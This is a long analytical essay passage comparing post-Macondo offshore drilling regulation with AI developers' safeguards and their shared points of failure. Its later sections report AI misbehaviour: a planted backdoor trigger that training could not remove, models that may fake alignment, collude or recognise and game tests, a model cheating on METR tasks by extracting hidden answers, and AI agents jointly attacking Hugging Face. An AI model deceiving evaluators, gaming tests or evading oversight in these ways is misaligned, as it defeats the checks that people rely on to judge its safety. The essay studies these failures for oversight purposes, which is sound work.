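When the Interior Department issued the 2023 rule, it agreed with the critics at least in part, saying that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". Under the new rule, operators had to begin analysing a blowout preventer failure within 90 days, and report it to both BSEE and a designated third party. Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October* reports that the rule also required remotely operated vehicles to be able to open and close every shear ram, and operators to send in test results within 72 hours if no inspector could watch the test. But E.P. Danenberger, a former Minerals Management Service official who writes Bud's Offshore Energy, warned that the proposed wording might make the performance standard for blowout preventers less rigorous.

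The February 2026 proposal would give operators 120 days to begin a failure analysis, as they had under the 2019 rule. They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if it had designated a third party to collect them. They would keep the outside certifier's qualifications on file and show them on request instead of submitting them. BSEE argued in the Federal Register (2026) that the extra month could spare operators from bringing a blowout preventer to the surface too early. In a letter to tribal nations, BSEE (2026) said the changes would not affect the equipment's operational requirements or harm safety.

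These changes are small. BSEE estimated that they would save all operators combined $434,412 over ten years, which is less than BP paid to hire the Deepwater Horizon for one day. With so little money at stake, the case for the proposal depends on whether the reports are really duplicates. Reporting to a third party has some merit, because companies may be franker with a body that cannot punish them. A retired engineer whose comments appeared on Bud's Offshore Energy in 2022 wanted operators to keep the option of reporting failures to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a government agency that does not police drilling. The case for leaving the certifiers' qualifications in the operator's files is weaker, because BSEE would then see them only if it already had a reason to ask.

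In August 2026 the department also proposed easing its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. According to Offshore's *US Interior Department proposes updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, the changes cover containment equipment, relief rigs and real-time monitoring of blowout preventers. The department again cited unnecessary burdens.

Since 2017, changes of president have driven each reconsideration of these rules. Although wells have not become easier to control, the regulator's view of which requirements are burdensome has changed with the administration.

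### Leasing and safety under one roof again

The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. On 3 April 2026, the Interior Department announced plans to reverse it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that on 10 July, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. One director is now responsible for offshore leasing, safety and environmental enforcement. Revenue collection, which the old agency also handled, remains in a separate office.

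In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department reasoned that two bureaus meant two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff, often in the same buildings. It also argued that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes mainly to companies' operational failures, not to the way the old agency was organised. The order left all the safety regulations adopted since 2010 in force.

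That argument is partly right. Investigators put most of the blame on the companies, and a lack of rules and expertise explains the 90-minute approval better than a desire for lease revenue. But the Commission also criticised the agency's conflicting missions. A regulator's conflicts matter even when it didn't cause the accident, because its job is to catch what companies miss. According to the order, the merger will improve safety but also advance the administration's "energy dominance" and critical minerals priorities, and one director now has to weigh these aims against each other.

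Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that Democrats in Congress had asked for an investigation and that leading lawmakers had warned the merger could weaken oversight. Stevenson reported similar warnings from people who had investigated the regulators after the blowout. Whether it does depends largely on how the new agency arranges its staff. The order gives the agency's director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the structure and establish "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement. By November, the agency had held its first sale of a seabed mining lease, The Maritime Executive reported in *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

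A secretary's order separated the safety and leasing bureaus, and another order reunited them. The safety regulator was therefore never independent of the department that wanted to sell the leases. Even while the bureaus were separate, the same assistant secretary supervised both.

### Making companies show that the risk is controlled

Offshore regulators in the United Kingdom, Norway and Australia put more of the burden of proof on the company than American regulators did. The Chemical Safety Board found that all three countries specifically required companies to address major accidents, while the American rules promoted safety and environmental protection in general.

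Britain adopted its version, the safety case, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Before a rig can operate, the company must describe the major accidents that could happen there and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator can reject the case.

The Chemical Safety Board wanted American companies to manage their most important barriers in a similar way, as "safety critical elements". A company would identify each barrier whose failure could cause or worsen a major accident, and write down what that barrier must be able to do. It would then test the barrier against that standard and correct any shortfall. A competent person independent of the work would check the result.

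At Macondo, someone would have had to specify how reliably the deadman should work and what pipe the blind shear ram should cut. Doing so could have exposed the wiring faults and the problem with the larger pipe. The Board argues more broadly that a list of required parts tends to reflect the last accident, while a duty to keep reducing risk also covers failures that no one has written a rule for.

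Evidence from Britain and Australia suggests that this approach has limits. Transocean's near miss on the Sedco 711 happened in British waters, under a safety case. In August 2009, a well at Australia's Montara field in the Timor Sea blew out after the cement at its bottom failed, and it leaked for about ten weeks. The Chemical Safety Board acknowledged that no country's system was a panacea and that companies could fail to carry out the intent of any of them.

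A written analysis can also miss the important weakness. Transocean already had a major-accident hazard assessment for the Deepwater Horizon. The Board found that the assessment identified the failure of blowout preventer components as a danger but did not address the blowout preventer's design capabilities. Under a safety case, a regulator could have sent such a document back, but only if its staff knew enough to see the gap. This approach needs regulators with more expertise than a checklist does, and the Minerals Management Service was short of expertise even for its existing rules.

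Accident rates are not enough to decide whether to adopt the foreign approach, because the North Sea did only slightly better than the US Gulf in the BOEM study and the two regions differ in many ways besides regulation. The best reason to adopt it is that it makes a company explain how its barriers could fail together, although a company that assumes they are independent can still produce a reassuring document.

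### Have blowouts become less likely?

BSEE counts losses of well control, a broader category than blowouts. According to *Loss of Well Control* (2012), an archived page of official statistics, it includes uncontrolled flow underground or at the surface, flow through a diverter (a system that sends fluid away from the rig), and uncontrolled flow caused by failed surface equipment or procedures. BSEE (2025) gives the number of these events and of new wells for each year since 2010. The rates below are calculated from those counts for groups of years, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

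| Years | Losses of well control | Wells begun | Rate per 1,000 wells | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 22 | 1,550 | 14 | 9 to 21 |
| 2015–2019 | 7 | 862 | 8 | 3 to 17 |
| 2020–2024 | 15 | 608 | 25 | 14 to 41 |

These figures show no sign of a lasting improvement. Losses of well control fell from 22 to 15 between the first period and the last, but drilling fell faster, so the rate per well begun appears to have risen. The intervals for those two periods overlap, so the rise could be chance. Wells begun are also an imperfect measure of activity, because some losses of control happen during repairs to old wells. Measuring against hours worked gives a similar result. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) reports a rate above 0.2 per million drilling hours in each year from 2021 to 2023, compared with an earlier high of 0.13 in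 2013. There were no losses of well control in 2024.

The timing is weak evidence that the rules changed the rate. The rate was low around the time of the 2016 rule, rose after the 2019 revision and dropped to zero in the first full year of the 2023 rule. But the low years began in 2015, before the first of these rules, and the 2019 revision left most requirements unchanged. The 14 events of 2021 to 2023 were five underground flows, six flows at the surface and three equipment failures. Attributing them to a change in the rules would require knowing which barriers had failed in each.

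Comparisons with the years before Macondo are even less reliable. The archived page lists 21 losses of well control from 2007 to 2009, but it also lists four for 2010 and three for 2011, while BSEE's current table lists two and five. A discrepancy of two events matters in these comparisons because a year may have fewer than ten.

Other figures look better. According to BSEE, the number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 126 in 2024, while active rigs fell from 124 to 49. Recorded injuries and illnesses fell from 1.25 to 0.58 per 200,000 hours worked. But the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), an assessment of how the industry's risk had changed since Macondo, warned that falling injury rates are not a good indicator of future disasters. BSEE's figures support this, since injuries became much rarer while losses of well control, relative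 to the amount of drilling, did not.

The assessment noted that industry and government had adopted only some of the reforms proposed after 2010. It treated the risk of catastrophe as a property of the whole system, including its regulation, that changes over time. Economic pressure, new leaders or cuts to maintenance and training can weaken barriers that once worked well. A reform that worked in 2012 may therefore be less effective now, even if it is still in force.

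The absence of another Macondo proves very little. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, companies drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters in the 25 years before 2010 without a single death from a loss of well control. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the risk of a fatal blowout was one in 25,000 for each well, and that the reforms did nothing to reduce it. Operators began 2,762 wells between 2011 and 2024, so:

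chance of no fatal blowout = (1 − 1/25,000)^2,762 ≈ 90 percent

A record with no fatal blowouts was therefore likely whether or not the reforms worked. To be 95 percent confident that the risk had fallen below one in 25,000, the regulator would need about 75,000 wells without a fatal blowout. At the pace of 2020 to 2024, drilling them would take about 600 years. Deepwater wells are probably riskier than the average of those 25,000 wells, which would shorten the wait, but it would still be too long to be useful.

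The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) recommends tracking process safety incidents instead, in which a barrier or control fails, whether or not a disaster follows. These incidents are much more common than blowouts, and good enough records of them can also show whether the same wells or crews keep having several kinds of failure. Blowout preventer failure reports are records of this kind, but BSEE has proposed to stop receiving them directly.

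## Do one AI developer's safeguards depend on the same decisions?

An oil company in the Gulf answers to a regulator that can demand a pressure test, and it usually hires other companies to drill and cement its wells. The companies that build the most capable AI models design, run and judge most of their safeguards themselves, while competing to build the next model. A few decisions by BP's engineers weakened several barriers at Macondo, and an AI developer may be able to weaken all its safeguards in the same way. That comparison is an inference, and it holds only if the same people control the safeguards and competition gives them a reason to loosen those safeguards.

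### Six safeguards and who controls them

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The version in force since 8 July describes in some detail who makes which decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, lists the company's monitoring and security measures.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Standard | Who judges it |
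|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Make the model behave as its developer intends | A public "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude | Anthropic |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Find out whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon | Thresholds in the policy, with no fixed list of tests | Anthropic's experts, sometimes with outside testers |
| Misuse filters | Block dangerous requests from users | At least as robust as Anthropic's first filters of this type | Anthropic, with help from outsiders it rewards for finding gaps |
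| Monitoring | Catch harmful behaviour by models or staff inside the company | A goal of logging and analysing all critical development work | Anthropic |
| Security | Stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | At least the company's present level of protection | Anthropic |
| Release decision | Hold back a model that is too dangerous | The benefits must justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

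The policy sets no budget for any of these safeguards. It gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure the work has enough resources. The same officer approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

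Anthropic also sets its own deadlines. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build a system that could find holes in its misuse filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company chose the goal, the date and the standard, and judged that it had passed. It describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

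BP's onshore team had similar reach when it designed the cement job, cancelled the log and planned to remove the mud. But Anthropic has internal checks that the Macondo team lacked. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trustees must also approve the decision. These checks make it harder for a few people to hide a problem, but they would help less if everyone in the company shared a mistaken belief, as the men on the rig did about the cement.

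OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, works in a broadly similar way. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical weapons, and in May OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. The company writes one report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on whether the model's safeguards are strong enough. According to The Decoder, both reports follow a strategy of defence in depth and inform the decision to release the model.

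AI models also increasingly help to run the safeguards, a shared dependence that Macondo's barriers did not have. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for signs of trouble, its system for attacking the filters is automated, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. In its policy, Anthropic warns that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and the evidence about whether they are safe. The model would then be what reliability engineers call a common cause of failure, affecting the training, the tests and the release decision at once.

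### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai tried to work out how far such failures overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took the idea of defence in depth from fields such as nuclear safety and applied it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They chose seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail:

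- The developer is unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in a less capable model.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Several AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure computer code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
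- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then judged each pairing from published research and their own reasoning. The counts below come from their table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
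| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find activity inside the model that corresponds to, say, honesty, and adjust it | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system would explain and predict without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
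| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger AI | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. Collusion between AIs also threatens two of them, but not human feedback. According to the table, a developer that already uses human feedback would therefore not cover any more conditions by adding the other two.

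Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a model that was pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering could work under most of the conditions that defeat debate. Only the last condition, the failure of good behaviour to carry over, could defeat both, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. But Dung and Mai knew of no advanced general-purpose model trained with debate, and did not know whether debate would fit into current training methods.

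Unlike the other conditions, the one about lost capability concerns the developer rather than the technique. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses in the table, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would adopt it, since the resulting models would probably be less capable than their rivals'. Under competitive pressure, developers might never install the best safeguard. Similarly, BP never installed a mechanical plug at Macondo.

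### How much can a table of judgements show?

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They deliberately left out dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and governance, so their results bear on only one of the six safeguards in Anthropic's policy. They found overlap between different ways of training a model, which does not show that a flaw in training would also defeat the company's security or its filters. They thought the methods they had left out were promising additions because those methods work differently.

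The choice of conditions also makes the overlap look larger. Dung and Mai concentrated on general failures, which they define as those that may affect many kinds of technique, and set aside failures specific to one. For example, their table omits a weakness of debate, which depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. The National Commission's list of time-saving decisions at Macondo was similarly selective.

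A shared condition also doesn't mean that two techniques will fail together. In the paper, a condition counts if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Two techniques might each fail one time in ten when a model is deceptive, but usually on different occasions. The table gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell this from a case in which one failure guarantees the other.

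Some of the table's judgements also conflict with the text. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. The text also counts extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. If the table matched the text, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two and would look much less independent of the others.

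Experiments provide firmer evidence. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against attacks could not reliably remove the trigger, even in combination. The experiment shows that several standard techniques can fail to remove the same flaw, but not how often such flaws arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

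### An opponent that looks for the gaps

The main objection to borrowing methods from industrial safety is that AI safeguards, unlike the barriers in an oil well, have to withstand intelligent adversaries. Someone trying to misuse an AI model will look for the weakest point in its safeguards, and a model working against its developer might do the same. Such an adversary can make unrelated defences fail together on purpose, so on this view it hardly matters whether they tend to fail together by chance.

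The adversary may not even need to be very clever. Suppose that two filters fail independently and that each misses one attack in 100, so that one in 10,000 gets past both. Someone who keeps trying new attacks has this chance of getting at least one through in 10,000 attempts:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

Independence between safeguards therefore protects much less against a persistent attacker than against an accident. A developer can recover some of that protection by watching for repeated attempts and closing the attacker's account, which is a reason to combine filters with monitoring instead of adding more filters. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot guarantee protection against "continually adaptive attackers", or against AI that may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

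Shared failures are still worth studying, although the objection is correct that low failure rates in ordinary use are weak evidence of how safeguards would withstand a determined attack. An attacker would look for a shared weakness first, because one method would then defeat several safeguards. Without a shared weakness, the attacker would need three different methods to steal the weights, avoid the monitors and fool the filters. Many failures also involve no attacker. A rushed team can misread a test result or leave a monitor switched off, and the comparison with Macondo still holds for such mistakes.

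Training can also hide a fault from the tests. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI models with refinery equipment. Some faults are evident, like a flat tyre on a moving car, and others are latent, like a flat spare. Developers can test a model by staging a situation where it might gain from deceiving them. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise a test and hide its deception, which would turn an evident fault into a latent one.

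That looks much like BP's mistake of judging the cement job by its full returns, although the essay does not mention Macondo. The harder a developer trains a model to pass a test, the less anyone can learn from a pass. After such training, the training and the test are closer to one safeguard than two, even if they look separate on an organisation chart.

### Rules that allow for rivals

Both companies' frameworks contain provisions about competitors. OpenAI added one in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out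 the provision. The conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next level of capability. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions.

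According to the policy, if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The policy is the plainest evidence that competition has shaped a safeguard, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. It doesn't show that anyone has released a more dangerous model as a result.

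In place of the old pledge, Anthropic made three promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while its lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
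| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these obliges Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind. In that case it says only that it would strongly consider pausing, which it could do in any situation. Its binding promises to delay therefore apply when delay would set it back least. The reasoning may still be sound, since a pause might hand the lead to someone worse. But it means a careless rival could weaken several of Anthropic's safeguards at once, much as schedule pressure can weaken several barriers on the same well.

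### Moving thresholds and shorter reviews

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In April 2026 the company strengthened oversight by giving the trustees the power to request an outside review of a risk report. But in May 2025 it decided that one level of security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and in July 2026 it revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

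That last revision shows how much can depend on the wording. One way to cross the threshold is for progress in AI to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up the work but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. In November the evaluation group METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR used a different measure and a different baseline, so its estimate does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the estimate is close enough that the definition,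 which Anthropic writes itself, could affect whether the threshold counts as crossed.

Anthropic records each of these changes and usually explains it, which is more than BP did when it rewrote its abandonment plan. Some of the explanations are reasonable, such as that full evaluations moved from every three months to every six because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Readers can judge whether the stated reasons make sense, but they can't tell whether a release date also influenced a decision.

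There is less evidence about the time developers spend on testing. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The shorter reviews may be worse, or OpenAI may have automated the slow parts, as it was then planning to do with some of its tests. Without data on the number and quality of tests before and after, the reports are better evidence of schedule pressure than of harm.

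### The delay of November 2026

The best evidence on the other side came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January so that it had time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

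Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

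Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a modeled estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. The group suspected that this estimate was slightly too low. It expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so the two estimates do not confirm each other.

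These estimates measure how much the delay changes when dangerous AI arrives, not how far it set Anthropic back or whether the company used the time well. Six weeks of better security could be worth having even if the next model arrived almost on schedule. How far the delay set Anthropic back is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the gap was simply a natural break between training runs. Another counted the transfer of researchers to safety work among several sacrifices that made this more than a delay.

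Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced. One day's price cannot show why people bought, but the rise makes it hard to argue that the markets force an AI company to hurry.

Competition may even improve safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies often then take more interest in the practice. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledged that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the danger but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares,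 and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing even when it hurt the company in the near term, and sometimes did not.

Mowshowitz's description would fit BP too. BP stopped drilling early at Macondo to protect the well, then sent the logging crew home to save a few hours. A costly act of caution shows that a company can resist pressure, but the company may still give in at other times. Anthropic's delay also doesn't make its safeguards more independent of one another, because the people who run the company chose to wait and could have chosen otherwise without breaking any firm promise.

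### Where the two cases differ

Three companies shared the main work at Macondo, and information got lost between them. The people relying on the cement did not learn that Halliburton's foam tests had failed, and the rig crew did not receive Transocean's warning from the North Sea. A single AI developer can pass on such information more easily, and its chief executive can order every team to stop. But BP's contractors had their own reputations and interests, and could in principle object. An AI developer's testers have less standing to refuse when they work for the same executives as the people training the model.

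Software is easier to test than a blowout preventer. Nobody appears to have tested the deadman system after the Deepwater Horizon arrived at Macondo, whereas Anthropic's attack system could test the misuse filters repeatedly. The company compared the results with nearly five months of attacks by outsiders. It can also patch a filter during a model's life or withdraw the model. These advantages weaken any prediction that faults in AI safeguards will stay hidden as long as the reversed wires did.

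This advantage has limits. A developer cannot recall stolen weights. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so one fault can affect all its users on the same day, whereas an equipment fault might affect only one rig. A model, unlike a valve, might behave better because it recognises a test. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

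The biggest difference is in how well people understand the hazards. Engineers know what a blowout is, roughly how often one occurs and what pressure a sound well should show. There is no such record for the most serious dangers from AI. The former ExxonMobil engineer used a figure of 5 to 10 percent, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for the chance that AI causes human extinction, but stressed that estimates vary enormously. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or what protection will then be enough.

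If the danger turns out to be small, correlated safeguards matter less than they did at Macondo. But uncertainty about the danger also makes it easier to explain away a bad result. The drill crew's test had a correct answer, and they needed a made-up physical explanation, the "bladder effect", to dismiss a reading of 1,400 psi. A developer wouldn't need such an explanation to dismiss an ambiguous result.

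### Do partly correlated safeguards still help?

Safeguards can be worth having even if they aren't fully independent. A second barrier that fails half the time when the first has failed still halves the number of accidents. Dung and Mai worry about overlap but still prefer defence in depth to searching for one perfect technique. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for more powerful AI, though he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones.

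Oil drilling supports the optimists here, because its barriers stopped most problems despite the many connections between them. In 2009, 65 of Transocean's 71 kicks did not get past a blowout preventer and onto a rig, even though the preventers depended on crews noticing the kicks. At Macondo in March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew contained a kick after missing it for half an hour.

But by Anthropic's own assessment, the later safeguards are least dependable when alignment training has failed most completely, which is when they matter most. In its August report, the company argued that its other safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a known alignment flaw, or an unknown one that appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if an unknown flaw affected the model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic considers such a flaw very unlikely, but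 that judgement rests partly on its experience with earlier models and on an alignment assessment it carried out itself.

Extra safeguards can also do harm if they make people less careful, as happened when BP's engineers counted on a later pressure test. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model less carefully because monitors will watch it, while the people running the monitors assume that the training worked. Some of the protection from each new safeguard would then only make up for the reduced care elsewhere.

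## What would make an AI developer's safeguards more independent?

A developer can make its safeguards less dependent on one group by giving part of a decision to someone outside that group, or by making the decision before anyone sees the test results. Some of these changes need only a new internal rule, while others need outsiders or a law.

### Authority to stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, management decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Neither arrangement gives the staff who run the tests a veto.

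Giving the head of the safety team a veto over releases would separate the judgement that a model is safe from the wish to release it. The head of safety would need a job and a budget that the chief executive couldn't take away, perhaps by reporting to the board or, at Anthropic, to the trustees. The main drawback is that false alarms would delay some releases.

A veto stops management from overruling a safety team that sees a danger, but it doesn't help when the team has missed the danger too. Transocean's crew had the authority to stop the job on 20 April and didn't use it, because they thought the well was sound.

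Requiring the safety team's written approval would be somewhat stronger, because a team that was merely unsure could hold up a release by not signing. Halliburton's cementing engineer sent BP a prediction of severe gas flow without drawing attention to it. He might have found it harder to sign a statement that the cement would hold.

### Pass marks and late changes

The men at Macondo had no written standard for the pressure test, so they decided what a reading of 1,400 psi meant after they saw it. AI developers can avoid this by writing down in advance which test results would stop a release. Anthropic publishes danger thresholds but no fixed list of tests for whether a model has reached them.

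A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule set in advance can matter. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Without the rule, anyone who wanted a particular answer could have justified it after seeing the results.

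But METR trusted none of the three figures, so a pass mark also needs a rule for results that nobody can interpret. The rule for pressure tests is that an inconclusive test counts as a failed one. Applied to AI, that rule could delay a harmless model just because the tests were too easy to cheat on. METR instead concluded that the model it tested was not far ahead of others, relying partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

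A pass mark is also of little use if the company can lower it a week before release. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its safety policy. California's law lets a developer revise its published framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither requirement necessarily covers a smaller change, such as dropping one test or loosening one filter. The chief counsel read BP's rules as having a similar gap for changes to procedures.

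It would be better for someone outside the project to review a change before it happens and ask which other safeguards relied on the old version. At Macondo, a reviewer who asked this would have found that only the cement would hold back the oil while the crew removed the mud. Such reviews take time, and they become a formality if the reviewer has too many to do or too little expertise. The offshore regulator approved BP's unusually deep plug in less than 90 minutes.

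### Outside evaluators and their terms

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access to models. The same page lists 15 evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, METR needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions.

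OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

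METR got better terms for a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. But each could redact its own non-public information, or drop out without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

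OpenAI had more control over an investigation in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability in July, hundreds of its AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the terms of their investigation into the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could look at and could redact non-public information. Their investigation covered only seven questions and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They could not query the internal model most involved, because OpenAI had locked it away.

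They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious. A model that tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour may do so both when it acts and when it reviews the record. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have made the review more independent.

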